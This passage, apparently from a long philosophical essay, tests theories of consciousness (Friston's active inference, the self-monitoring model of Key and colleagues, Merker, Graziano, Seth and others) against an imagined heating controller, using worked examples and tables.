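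Acting can also lower free energy. A system whose model makes one reading very probable can change the world until it gets that reading. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Friston said that a thermostat, if it could have beliefs, might believe that its world is at 22 °C and would act to correct any departure from that temperature. Whyte and colleagues treat reflexes and other automatic actions in the same way. As with the Watt governor, such a description can fit a device that computes nothing about the future.

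### Expected free energy

A system cannot calculate the surprise of readings it has not yet received, so choosing between future actions requires a different quantity. Whyte and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, introduce it at the point where a system has to consider what would happen if it did one thing or another. Expected free energy scores each course of action π by the readings that the model predicts for it:

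G(π) = D_KL[q(o | π) || p(o | C)] + E_q(s | π)[H(p(o | s))]

Lower scores are better. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted readings are from the preferred ones. The preferences, C, are probabilities, so a controller "prefers" 20 °C if its model gives readings of 20 °C a high probability. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about the sensor's reading in each state the room might be in. Whyte and colleagues also subtract a term for novelty, which rewards actions that would give the system more information about its own model. This term is zero in the example below because the controller's model already includes the reliability of its sensors.

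The controller can heat now, wait, or take another reading. Heating adds 2 °C, so an 18 °C room reaches 20 °C and a 20 °C room reaches 22 °C. Waiting leaves the temperature unchanged. The extra reading is slow but always correct, and the heater stays off during it. The controller's preferences give "right" a probability of 90% and "wrong" 10%.

| Probability that the room is at 18 °C | Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
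|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Heat now | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 50% | Wait | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 50% | Take another reading | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 80% | Heat now | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 80% | Wait | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 80% | Take another reading | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |

With even odds, each action has a 50% chance of leaving the room at 20 °C, so the predicted probability of "right" is 0.5. The risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, in all three cases. The ordinary sensor adds 0.50 for ambiguity and the careful measurement adds nothing, so measuring is the best action.

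Now suppose that the ordinary sensor has reported "wrong", which raises the probability of 18 °C to 80%. Heating will probably bring the room to 20 °C. Allowing for the sensor's mistakes, the controller expects it to report "right" 68% of the time after heating, and heating becomes the best action. (Whyte and colleagues have the system choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^−G. With even odds, this controller would measure 45% of the time, and heat or wait 27% of the time each.)

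The measurement does not warm the room, so a controller that scored only the next temperature would rate it no better than waiting. Scoring actions by expected free energy can lead a system to look for information before it acts, as people and animals do, but the calculation for three actions takes only a few lines of code.

### Friston's argument

Friston thinks of consciousness as a process, like evolution or the weather. His 2017 essay for the magazine Aeon, *The Mathematics of Mind-Time*, recommends replacing "consciousness" with "evolution" in a question to see whether the question still makes sense. Evolution isn't for anything, and he suspects the same is true of consciousness.

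Friston's 2018 paper starts from things that keep returning to the same states. A drop of oil in water stays a drop, while a drop of ink soon disperses. Friston argues that anything that persists like the oil must act in ways that minimise surprise, so we can describe it as inferring the causes of what affects it. The same description applies to natural selection, in which bodies vary and those that suit their environment survive. If all inference were conscious, evolution would be conscious too, which Friston thinks is unlikely.

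Friston contrasts a virus with a vegan. Both respond adaptively, but only the vegan has a model of the future. A system can infer the consequences of its actions only if its model extends beyond the present, a property Friston calls temporal thickness. Such a model also has counterfactual depth, because possible outcomes multiply with each further step and most of them will never happen. Natural selection selects among organisms competing in the present, whereas a vegan choosing lunch selects among possible futures within a single system. Friston concludes that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future".

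Dennett's Popperian creatures also test actions in an inner model, but Dennett was only classifying ways of arriving at an action. Friston also claims that systems which do this are conscious, on the grounds that they "have beliefs about what it is like to act". The wording resembles Nagel's, but Friston's glossary defines a belief as a probability distribution. The heating controller has a probability distribution over what its sensor would read if the heater came on. This is a belief in Friston's technical sense, but it does not follow that there is anything it is like to be the controller.

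Friston also appeals to sleep, anaesthesia and coma. An unconscious person may still have reflexes, which deal only with the here and now, and he suggests that people lose consciousness when their models lose their temporal thickness. He notes that researchers often ask minimally conscious patients to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. A patient who can do so is very probably conscious. But failing the test does not show that a patient has no experience, because the patient may be in pain and unable to imagine anything on request.

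Pain is a more general problem for the proposal. A stubbed toe hurts before the person has considered what to do about it, and it is not obvious why that experience should need a model of the future. Friston could say that the person has the capacity to plan, whether or not they are using it, but a heating controller that plans once every ten minutes also has that capacity between plans.

"Thickness" can also mean the felt length of the present moment. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) cites a Buddhist estimate of 65 moments to a snap of the fingers, or about 15 milliseconds each. It argues that a system cannot perceive this length in its surroundings and must infer it from past and possible future moments. This length is different from a planning horizon, since planning a day ahead would not imply that a controller's present lasts a day.

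### What Friston says about simple systems

Friston denies that very simple systems are conscious, but he has drawn the line in several ways. In the 2018 paper, a virus is not conscious because it does not model the consequences of its actions. In the Nautilus interview, he required that a system control precision, the weight it gives to different sources of information. For example, a person can attend to a lamp at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes. According to Friston, a system that can choose in this way has "a bit of an inner life", but an oil droplet cannot make such choices.

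Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, accept that consciousness is a vague concept and that some conscious and non-conscious systems differ only in degree. Chalmers would reject this, since he thinks there must be a fact about whether a system has experience.

Friston's most recent statement is more demanding. In an interview with the writer Tony Sobrado, Friston and Sobrado (2026), in *If I Exist, I Have Adapted*, discuss what kind of generative model subjective experience requires. Friston says that the free energy principle, the general claim behind active inference, is not itself a theory of consciousness. He looks for experience in things "beyond thermostats, viruses and small insects", and names several features that their models would need:

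- The model includes the consequences of the system's actions, so that the system can select among them.
- It includes the hypothesis that the system itself is the one acting.
- It has several layers, and the deeper ones can infer that the system is acting in a particular context and mental state, and can influence the layers below, for instance by directing attention.

He adds that there must be some separation between a system's internal processes and its action on the world. He also says that without other beings like oneself, subjective experience would be unnecessary, because there would be no need to work out who did what. Taken literally, this suggests that a child who grew up alone might have no experience, which is very hard to believe. He had earlier told Nautilus, more plausibly, that a child who had never seen another mammal would need no notion of a self.

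### The minimal theory

Whyte, Friston and colleagues review active inference models of particular experiences and ask what the models have in common. One model is of binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different image in each eye sees them alternately. The model attends to one image at a time and becomes less certain about the other, until the ambiguity term in expected free energy favors switching. Whyte and colleagues predict that rewarding people for one image will make them see it for longer, and that lowering its contrast will cancel the effect.

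The review identifies three claims in the models it covers. The first is that all behaviour minimises free energy or expected free energy. The second is that what a person experiences corresponds to the states their brain has inferred, so experience cannot change unless those inferences change. The third is that an inference is conscious if it can inform a choice between actions, which requires it to be fairly precise and to last longer than momentary changes in sensation. The review places the transition to conscious inference where the brain turns continuous signals into distinct categories.

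The last commitment distinguishes conscious from unconscious inferences. Whyte and colleagues support it mainly by noting that a person has to choose between distinct alternatives to report whether a stimulus was present. But as Block warns, being able to report something shows access consciousness, not necessarily phenomenal experience.

Whyte and colleagues regard their condition as necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but they are agnostic about very different systems. They have good reason to be, because without the restriction to brains like ours, the condition would seem to imply that the heating controller in the example is conscious. The controller receives a continuously varying temperature, sorts it into "right" and "wrong", and uses the result to choose among actions.

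Whyte and colleagues also simulated sleep, using a model whose lower level tracked single tones and whose upper level tracked longer patterns of tones. When they made the upper level less certain about how patterns unfold over time, its response to a broken pattern almost disappeared, while the lower level still responded to an odd tone. Recordings from sleeping people show the same combination. This fits Friston's suggestion that sleep makes a model thinner, but they acknowledge that the simulation does not by itself explain why sleepers lose consciousness. Presumably few people think the program was conscious before the change.

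### Having a choice of actions

Some philosophers sympathetic to Friston's approach regard a deep self-model and the minimising of expected free energy as possible markers of consciousness, but deny that minimising expected free energy is sufficient for it. In their view, a conscious creature is aware of a range of things it could do and can compare them with its goals.

The philosophers draw on the case of DF, a patient whose brain damage left her without visual awareness of the size or shape of objects. She can post a letter through a slot, so her vision still guides her hand, but she cannot show the slot's width with her fingers. If she has to wait after a brief glimpse of an object, she no longer adjusts her grip to its size. When experimenters gave her objects without the usual clues from colour and setting, she often failed to choose a grip suited to using them. She can carry out an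 action that someone has already specified, but her vision does not show her which actions she could choose. They conclude that the same loss explains why she does not experience shape.

The case supports a link between experience and the availability of options, because DF lacks both for the same visual features. But the damage might have removed them independently, and a person who is otherwise awake and conscious provides only limited evidence about a device that has never been conscious. If being aware of one's options means pausing to consider close alternatives, a controller could do that by running a longer simulation whenever its two best plans scored nearly the same. Defenders of the view require more than this, including goals that arise from the needs of a living body.

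### A heating controller that looks ahead

The planner described earlier for the imaginary room compares eight plans for the next hour by adding up squared deviations from 20 °C. It never calculates an expected free energy, but under certain assumptions it ranks the plans as Friston's proposal would. Suppose that its model predicts a single temperature at each step and its sensor is perfect. There is then no ambiguity, and the risk at each step is −ln p(o | C). If the controller's preferred probability for a temperature T is proportional to e^−(T − 20)², the expected free energy of a plan equals its total squared deviation plus a constant that is the same for every plan. The two plans that tied for the best score would therefore tie again.

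The planner therefore does what Friston describes, in a very simple form. It simulates several futures that depend on its own actions and selects among them within a single system. A defender of the proposal has to accept that the planner has experience, require deeper simulation, or add another condition.

One could consistently accept that any system that predicts the consequences of its own actions has experience. This criterion would even answer Chalmers's challenge to name what a thermostat lacks, since a bimetal thermostat has no model of its future. But it would also apply to chess programs, which simulate the consequences of their own moves, and to much other ordinary software. Most people would say that this attributes experience to too many systems.

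It is difficult to set a minimum depth of planning for consciousness. The Neurothermostat considers 4,096 plans over two hours. An engineer could extend its horizon to four hours by changing one number, which would give it 2²⁴ plans, or nearly 17 million, though evaluating them might take too much computation. A mouse running from a cat probably looks only a few seconds ahead. Friston suggests that another sign of depth is how long a system takes to return to the same states. He goes to midnight mass every Christmas, while a virus has no yearly habits. But a heating system also repeats itself every winter, and some comets take centuries to return. If consciousness is vague, a defender of the depth criterion does not need an exact threshold, but does need a scale that places the mouse well above the heating controller, and neither hours nor numbers of plans provide one.

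The conditions that Friston added in 2026 look more promising, but a simple program can meet at least a basic version of each. Suppose the planner's heater has been on for 20 minutes and should have warmed the room by 0.5 °C, but the temperature has risen by 0.8 °C. The program could attribute 0.5 °C to its own heater and the rest to someone else, who may have lit a fire, and so distinguish its own actions from another agent's. The controller that could take a careful measurement already chose between sources of information, which is roughly what Friston asked for in the Nautilus interview. In a layered version, one program might set how much weight another gives to each of its sensors.

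A defender can reply that these imitations are too crude, and that a real self-model or real attention involves much more. That may be right, but the defender then has to say what more is involved without simply saying that the system is conscious. Otherwise the condition cannot help us decide which systems have experience.

Planning may not imply awareness outside animals. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, define experiential awareness as the ability to identify a here and now that includes oneself, and to tell the present from the past. They argue that mammals needed this ability to plan, because they imagine possible futures with much of the same neural machinery they use for sensing, which can trigger automatic reactions. Unless the brain kept track of what was real, an imagined predator could set off a real fight-or-flight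 response. Engineers can build a planner without those reactions, so they conclude that a machine could have any level of intelligence without experiential awareness.

Their definition concerns what a system can do, and they take no position on whether the awareness is phenomenal. Showing that a machine does not need awareness also does not show that it lacks it. But if they are right about mammals, planning and awareness may occur together in us because of how our brains evolved, and we would then have much less reason to infer awareness from planning in a device. The heating planner stores forecasts and measurements separately in memory, so a simulated cold room never triggers the heater by accident.

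### Simulating a conscious system and being one

Experience may also depend on how a system carries out its inferences. Wiese and Friston (2021) argue in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* that the free energy account has implications for what it takes to be a conscious system rather than just simulate one. If so, a heating controller might calculate every quantity in Friston's theory and still have no experience.

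Simulating a process sometimes carries it out and sometimes does not. Weather, one of Friston's comparisons for consciousness, is an example of the second kind, since a computer can simulate a storm without producing any rain. But a computer that simulates someone adding 2 and 3 does obtain 5. Functionalists expect consciousness to be more like addition, while Searle, who thinks that experience depends on the brain's causal powers, expects it to be more like the storm.

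Friston's description of the brain suggests one way to distinguish it from an ordinary digital controller. In the 2026 interview, he says that the same neural processes can be described either in terms of energy and physical change or as the updating of beliefs. The brain's movement from one physical state to the next is the updating. In the controller, the connection between physical change and updating is less direct. The probability that the room is cold is a number stored in memory. A processor fetches the number, changes it and writes it back, and the same circuits could be calculating a payroll a moment later. On this view, the controller manipulates a description of an inference without going through the inference itself.

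One objection is that the number in memory is also a physical state, and changing it changes what the heater does. The processor gets from one estimate to the next indirectly, but it is not clear why that should prevent experience. Someone who thinks experience requires a direct physical process would have to explain why directness matters for feeling, and not only for speed or efficiency.

Even if the distinction is sound, it would not exclude every simple device. The imaginary room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outside, and a capacitor loses charge through a resistor according to the same equation. An engineer could build a small circuit whose voltage changes as the room's temperature would, but thousands of times faster, and use it to test each heating plan in turn. The changing voltage would itself be the forecast, with no processor updating a number in memory.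 Someone who doubts that a capacitor and a few resistors could feel anything will need a condition besides directness. One candidate is that the predictions must help keep the system in existence, as the brain's predictions help keep the body alive.

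## Prediction of a system's own internal processing

Some neuroscientists think experience depends on a system predicting its own processing. The heating planner predicts the temperature of a room, which is outside it, so on this view it might lack something essential even if its predictions were perfect. In *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022) defend a version of this view and name the parts a nervous system would need.

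Key and colleagues start from the idea that experience requires awareness, since a patient under deep anaesthesia who is unaware of a stimulus has no experience of it. Because a brain deals only with the neural signals that stimuli produce, they conclude that its awareness must be awareness of its own processing. They count a system as aware of a process, at least implicitly, when it can predict how the process's inputs relate to its outputs. They call this awareness "preconscious" because it need not feel like anything.

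In their example, a smoke alarm's detector sends a signal that sets off a siren. For the system to be aware in their sense, a second circuit must receive a copy of the detector's signal and learn to predict whether the siren will sound; only registering the siren would add nothing. A comparator then checks each prediction against what happens, and the accuracy of the predictions measures how aware the system is.

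Very simple devices could have awareness of this kind. A smoke alarm has so few possible inputs and outputs that a monitor could soon predict it perfectly, and the alarm would then score higher than most people, who often misjudge how they will react. Key and colleagues can accept this, since they don't claim that the alarm would feel anything. But "aware" then means little more than "accurately modelled". Anaesthetised patients lack awareness in the ordinary sense, but this does not show that they have lost a model of their own processing.

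### The three tiers

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) describes the first tier as detection and recognition within a sensory pathway. When something burns the skin, sensory neurons respond, and neurons in the spinal cord combine their signals, which begins to identify the type of injury. The pathway leads to a response, such as pulling the hand away.

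The second tier is a forward model outside the pathway. It receives a copy of the pathway's input and predicts the pathway's response. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the actual response and sends the difference back to the model, which adjusts itself to make the next error smaller. The prediction also goes to the pathway and biases it towards the expected response, which reduces noise and saves time.

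The third tier is another forward model, which predicts the output of the first. It receives the same sensory input, along with information from the rest of the brain. The comparator also calculates this model's error, and the model sends its prediction to the first model and to many other parts of the brain.

If I is the input, G the information from elsewhere and O the pathway's response, then the predictions P and errors E are

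P₁ = f₁(I),  E₁ = O − P₁

P₂ = f₂(I, G),  E₂ = P₁ − P₂

The functions f₁ and f₂ change as the system learns. Key and colleagues require the system to compute them afresh for each input, so stored, model-free predictions count only as first-tier processing. They also distinguish their models from those in predictive coding, a theory closely related to active inference. Predictive coding models sit in the sensory pathway and infer what caused the incoming signals. Key and colleagues think such models might explain what a person experiences, but not the person's awareness of it.

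### A heating controller with two stacked models

An engineer could build all three tiers into the imaginary room's controller. Suppose the first tier is the proportional rule described earlier, with a set point of 20 °C. At 19.6 °C, the rule gives the radiators 40% of full power. The first forward model receives the same temperature reading and learns to predict how much power the radiators will get, so after practice it also predicts 40%.

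Suppose someone takes a shower, and the boiler diverts half of this heat to the hot water. The radiators get only 20%, but the first model receives no information about the water, so it still predicts 40%. If it corrects half of its error every minute and the room stays at 19.6 °C, its next predictions are 30%, 25% and 22.5%. After the shower, its predictions rise gradually back toward 40%.

The second model also receives a signal from the water meter. It learns to predict the first model's output, which falls whenever the water is running and averages 24% over a ten-minute shower. When the next shower begins, the second model predicts 24% and sends this figure to the first model. If the first model uses it, its first error is 4 percentage points instead of 20. The second model can also send its prediction to other equipment, such as an electric heater in the bathroom.

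*Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) presents an earlier version of the framework, in which each part corresponds to a region of the human cortex that responds to painful stimuli. The table lists these regions beside the parts of the controller.

| Part of the framework | Proposed region in human pain | Heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory pathway | Posterior mid-cingulate cortex | Proportional rule and boiler |
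| First forward model | Secondary somatosensory cortex | Predicts radiator heat from the temperature |
| Second forward model | Posterior insula | Predicts the first model's output from the temperature and the water meter |
| Comparator | Anterior insula | Two subtractions |

### Why Key and colleagues require a second model

Key and colleagues argue that one forward model is not enough for awareness. The cerebellum uses such models to control movement, but people can be aware without a cerebellum. A model that receives only local information also makes mistakes whenever something elsewhere affects the pathway. An animal that relied on such a model might respond to a thorn in its foot and ignore an approaching predator. Several independent models could cover more of what matters, but they would be difficult to coordinate, and engineers have found that stacking models simplifies the processing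 and improves performance.

Key and Brown compare the arrangement to a coal-fired power station. A computer model predicts the station's energy output from its coal input, and human operators oversee the model using information it lacks, such as coal deliveries and market conditions. In a brain, the second forward model would fill the operators' role by overseeing the first.

Most of these arguments suggest that two models control better than one. They do not show that experience requires good control, or that it becomes possible with a second model rather than a third. The example of the cerebellum is relevant to experience, but it shows only that one forward model is not sufficient. The cerebellum might lack experience because it has no second model, or for some other reason.

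### A necessary condition drawn from the human cortex

Key and colleagues say that their architecture is necessary for experience but not sufficient, so the framework can rule out experience in animals that lack the architecture but cannot show that any animal feels. They regard all three tiers as preconscious, and they do not explain how the last prediction becomes conscious or why it should feel like anything.

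Proponents of the architecture with two forward models compare it to a wing. Birds, bats and insects have wings made of different tissues, but all these wings share features that produce lift, and an animal without those features cannot fly by flapping. Aerodynamics explains why flight requires those features, but no comparable theory explains why experience should need two forward models. The case that it does therefore depends heavily on evidence from humans, who can say what they feel.

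Much of that evidence concerns the cerebral cortex. Surgeons have produced sensations in awake patients by stimulating the cortex electrically, and soldiers with shrapnel wounds to the cortex have lost feeling. Key and Brown also cite recordings from inside the brain, in which the proposed pathway and first model respond about 120 to 140 milliseconds after a painful stimulus and the posterior insula responds at about 180. People become aware of the pain at roughly 330 milliseconds. Key and colleagues use the cortex to work out which computations matter, then look for circuits in other animals that could perform the same computations. They do not say that other animals need a cortex.

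Some patients pose a problem for the proposed regions. A man known as Roger still feels pain normally despite severe damage to both insulae. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a patient who lost both insulae to encephalitis but told an interviewer that he had a sense of self, and joked about a brain transplant. Key and Brown reply that Roger still had 22% of his left insula, and that his brain had about 30 years to reorganise before the tests. They do not claim that the insula is necessary, since other regions might contain suitable models.

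That reply is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to refute with brain injuries, because some undamaged region might always have taken over. The injuries that do abolish pain show that people need certain circuits to feel it, but not that they need them because one part predicts another.

### The fruit fly

Key and colleagues looked for the architecture in the fruit fly. A larva bends and rolls like a corkscrew when something hot touches it. Sensory neurons excite neurons in the nerve cord, which excite motor neurons, and this circuit can produce the escape without the brain. Key and colleagues found no separate monitor or comparator in the nerve cord, so they conclude that the nerve cord cannot support pain.

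The fly's brain is a harder case because it does contain a comparator. Flies use a region called the mushroom body to learn that a smell precedes something harmful. Certain dopamine neurons compare the mushroom body's output with the incoming signal of harm and send back the difference as a teaching signal. Key and colleagues discount this comparator for two reasons. The dopamine neurons combine signals about smell and harm, so their activity cannot represent pain alone. They are also part of the loop that produces the behaviour, and do not monitor it from outside.

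In adult flies, Key and colleagues examined two more regions that process harmful stimuli, the fan-shaped body and the lateral horn. A comparator needs an exact copy of the output it checks. They found regions that exchange signals to control movement, but none that receive such copies and return errors to a model. They conclude that fruit flies, and insects with similar brains, do not feel pain.

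This conclusion depends on a fine distinction. Key and colleagues hold that a brain deals only with its own signals, so the mushroom body's prediction of harm also concerns an internal signal. Its position in the circuit is the main reason it does not qualify. Key and Brown want monitors to be separate so that monitoring and sensory processing do not corrupt each other, and so that the whole system can use the predictions. But these reasons again concern good control. The separation is also incomplete in their own framework, because each model's predictions influence the process below it.

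Key and colleagues call their conclusion defeasible and accept that their framework may be deficient or their knowledge of insect brains incomplete. Researchers have since published wiring diagrams of whole larval and adult fruit fly brains, which should make the anatomical claim easier to check, although a wiring diagram alone does not show what each region computes.

### The case for the midbrain

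Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects probably have experience. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* explains that they relied on the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the midbrain, a much older part of the brain than the cortex, is sufficient for experience. The midbrain combines information from several senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, and uses the model to guide movement. Barron and Klein argue that the insect brain's central complex does the same.

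Merker places consciousness between the construction of this "world space" and the animal's actions within it. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* notes that he also gives a large role to feelings and moods, which bias the animal's decisions. His account does not require the brain to predict its own processing.

Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his report of reading more than 26,000 messages from an online group of parents and carers. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. He judged the children responsive enough to count as conscious by ordinary neurological criteria. Earlier researchers had reached the same conclusion about four other children.

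Key and colleagues object that Merker neither analysed scans of the children's brains nor tested their senses systematically. Such children often have some cortex left, as Merker noted, and young brains can reorganise after damage. Key and colleagues add that removing the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that Merker emphasises, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and monkeys, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind.

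The experiments on the superior colliculus suggest that vision does not require it, but Barron and Klein's argument depends on the midbrain being sufficient for experience, not necessary for it. Human blindness bears more directly on their argument, because a person with damage confined to the visual cortex still has a working midbrain yet reports seeing nothing. Merker's defenders could say that the midbrain has visual experience the person cannot report, but this would be as hard to test as Chalmers's similar suggestion about other brain processing.

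Key and colleagues seem to have the stronger evidence about human vision. We can infer less from it about insects, whose brains might produce experience with circuits unlike those in either the human cortex or midbrain.

### A network that bets on another network

Cleeremans tied consciousness to learned knowledge of one's own states. He and his colleagues simulated a simple version of such learning with two artificial neural networks. The first learned to identify the digits 0 to 9. Its seven inputs represented the shape of a digit as shown on a digital watch. It had 100 internal units and ten outputs, one for each digit.

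The second network received the activity of the first network's internal units, not the digits themselves. It had 100 internal units and two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. It learned to bet high when the first network was right and low when the first network was wrong. Both networks trained at the same time for 200 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results of ten simulations.

The first network improved steadily from chance (10%) to 100% correct. The second did well at the start because the first was nearly always wrong, so a low bet was nearly always right. It fell to its own chance level of 50% by about the fortieth round, then improved along with the first. When the second network learned much more slowly, its performance dipped and recovered less.

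Cleeremans compares the low point to acting on unconscious knowledge. By then the first network could identify digits well above chance, but the second could not distinguish the first's correct answers from its wrong ones, much as in blindsight. He interprets the later improvement as representing a shift towards conscious processing.

The averaged results do not show that the second network had learned to recognise individual mistakes. A gambler who ignored the first network's internal activity and knew only the proportion p of its answers that were right could always bet low when p was below one half and high when it was above. The gambler would then win a proportion max(p, 1 − p) of the bets, which is 90% when p is 10%, 50% when p is 50%, and 100% when p is 100%. The gambler's success rate would therefore also fall and then recover as the first network improved.

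Later simulations came closer to human data, reproducing how people's bets relate to their performance in blindsight, artificial grammar learning and a gambling task. In the blindsight and grammar simulations, the second network was independent of the first and connected to it through comparator units, much as in the framework of Key and colleagues. These results support an account of how people judge their own performance, but such judgements are evidence only about access consciousness in Block's sense.

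A second network could also help a system tell perception from hallucination. If something activated the first network's internal units directly, that network would "identify" a digit that was not there. A second network that had learned which inputs normally produce which internal patterns could detect that the pattern did not match the input. A reporting thermostat that detected its own faulty sensor would have a simple version of the same ability.

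### Attention schema theory

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the self-model that matters is a model of attention, the process by which a brain handles some signals more deeply than others. His attention schema theory holds that the brain uses a simplified model of attention to help control it, much as it uses a rough model of the body to control the limbs. The model leaves out neurons and competing signals, and represents attention as something like an invisible mental grasp of objects.

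According to Graziano, people rely on this model when they say they have subjective awareness. They are certain they have an inner experience because the model, which is useful but inaccurate, represents them as having one. His position is therefore close to illusionism, and anyone who thinks experience is more than the belief that one has it will find the explanation incomplete.

Graziano appeals to the control engineering principle that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls. A bimetal thermostat works without one, so the principle does not prove that the brain must have a model of attention. But it makes such a model plausible, because attention changes quickly and is hard to control. Graziano also points out that people can attend to something without being aware of it. He would expect this if awareness were an imperfect model of attention, but other theories can explain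 it too.

### What these authors could say about the controller

The controller with two stacked models has every part that Key and colleagues require. Their definition of awareness covers artificial systems, so they would have to say that the controller is preconsciously aware of its own processing. They would not have to say that it feels anything, because they claim only that this architecture is necessary for feeling. They could also argue that experience depends on a nervous system, but that would exclude the controller whatever models it contained. Either way, a short program passes a test that, on their account, a fruit fly with about 100,000 neurons fails. This result is consistent with their view, but it suggests that passing the test is very weak evidence of experience.

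Merker, Barron and Klein could say that the controller has no experience because it has no moving body to model. A robot vacuum cleaner would be harder for them to rule out. Many such robots combine signals from several sensors to track their position on a map, steer by the result, and return to the charger when the battery runs low. To exclude these robots, the three would have to restrict their claim to brains or say what else the midbrain contributes. The feelings and moods in Merker's account might be the missing element, but they raise the same problem as Cleeremans's "caring".

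Graziano's theory requires a model of attention, whereas the controller predicts heat. An engineer could give the controller 20 temperature sensors, let it process only three at a time, and add a model that predicts which three it will select. This would be a crude model of attention, but it would contain only sensor numbers and would not represent the device as having an inner experience, so Graziano could deny that the device is conscious. If the model did represent the device as having an inner experience, and the device used the model to control its attention, he would have little reason to treat the device's claims to awareness differently from ours.

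Cleeremans could grant that the second model gives the controller some knowledge of its own states. He would still deny that the controller is conscious, because it does not care about anything. If its predictions fail, the room gets cold, but the controller keeps operating as before.

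## Needs and the felt difference between good and bad

A heating controller that keeps working in a freezing room is not harmed when its predictions fail. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this is why it feels nothing. They hold that prediction matters for experience only in a system that needs some outcomes rather than others.

### Jonas's critique of cybernetics

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar argument in a 1953 critique of cybernetics. Ten years earlier, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purpose in terms of feedback. By their account, a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship behaves purposefully because it corrects its course according to how far off target it is. They also distinguished feedback with prediction from feedback without it. A cat chasing a mouse uses prediction, because it runs to where the mouse is about to be.

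Jonas replied that a thing can serve a purpose without having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it, and it would still do so if it predicted the ship's movements as a cat predicts a mouse's. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had described mechanical counterparts of an animal's senses and muscles, but Jonas thought they had left out the need, felt as hunger or fear, that connects the two in an animal.

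He traced need to metabolism. An animal constantly replaces the matter in its body and dies if it stops doing so, whereas a machine exists whether or not it is running. He wrote, "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". The neuroscientist Anil Seth opens his argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) with this line.

The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Frozen embryos barely metabolise, yet doctors can thaw them years later. A candle flame exists only while it burns, but nobody thinks it matters to the flame whether it goes out. So having to keep going is not enough to give something a stake in what happens. Unlike a flame, an organism also acts to keep itself going.

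### Sensing without feeling

Even acting to stay alive may not be enough for experience. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, point out that bacteria detect chemicals and pressure at their membranes and respond in ways that keep them alive, and that plants do something similar. They call this sensing. It is intelligent in its way, but they consider it "covert", because the organism does not represent its own condition and so cannot experience it. They reject some biologists' proposal that every cell is conscious.

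In their view, feeling requires a nervous system that can map the inside of the body. They think consciousness began with homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and the feeling of body temperature. Through these feelings, an animal senses how well its life is going and what it may need to do next. Images of the outside world then combine with the feelings to give the animal a point of view.

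Damasio and Damasio attribute homeostatic feelings to two features of the nervous system. First, the nerves that carry signals from the body's interior have little insulation, and parts of the system lie outside the barrier that keeps many chemicals in the blood away from the brain. Nearby molecules can therefore affect the nerves directly, so nervous and bodily processes mix. Second, the nervous system lies entirely within the body it monitors and can change what it detects. After an injury, it can produce pain and release chemicals that reduce the pain.

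Described this abstractly, these features do not exclude much. A bimetal thermostat hangs inside the room it regulates, the room's warmth acts directly on the strip, and the device changes the temperature it detects. A room is not a living body and a strip is not a nervous system, but if life and nerves distinguish the two cases, we still need to know why exposed nerves in a living body should produce feeling. Damasio and Damasio judge that they do, but do not derive this from anything more basic.

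Their account also implies that having needs is not enough for feeling. They hold that a wilting plant feels nothing, even though it needs water to survive.

### Seth on emotion and the living body

Seth gives prediction a larger role. He starts from the idea that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. He thinks emotions and moods depend on the brain's best guesses about signals from inside the body.

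Predictions about the outside world mainly serve to find out what is there, while predictions about the body mainly serve to control it. Predictions about the body can therefore act as set points, as in Baltieri and Buckley's account of a PID controller. For example, a brain might "predict" a certain blood pressure and then bring it about.

Seth suggests that these two uses of prediction explain why seeing and feeling are so different. On this account, we see objects in space because vision depends on predictions about what is there, and we feel that things are going well or badly because emotion depends on predictions that keep the body within safe limits.

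This is a plausible explanation of why emotions have valence, given that they are felt, but it doesn't explain why regulation should involve feeling. One of Seth's own examples is the rise in blood pressure that keeps us from fainting when we stand up. The body makes this adjustment in advance, and our lives may depend on it, but we usually feel nothing. So even within a living body, something must distinguish the regulation we feel from the rest.

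Seth borrows Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His main reason is that a living body maintains itself at every level. A neuron sends signals, but it also has to stay alive, and some of its apparently spontaneous firing may prevent harmful chemicals from building up. We can separate a heating program from the chip that runs it, but separating what a neuron computes from what it does to survive is much harder.

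He also appeals to autopoiesis, the process by which a system continually regenerates its own parts and boundary, as cells do. A car factory does not do this, because it produces cars rather than its own parts, and neither does a computer.

Seth presents these points as reasons to doubt that machines could be conscious, but he does not claim they prove it impossible, and he allows that life might not have to be based on carbon. The mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that very simple systems have unexpected abilities, which makes it hard to set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Both replies weaken the case for restricting experience to life, but neither shows that a heating controller has the properties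 Seth discusses, and a heating controller does not regenerate its own parts.

### Machines with needs

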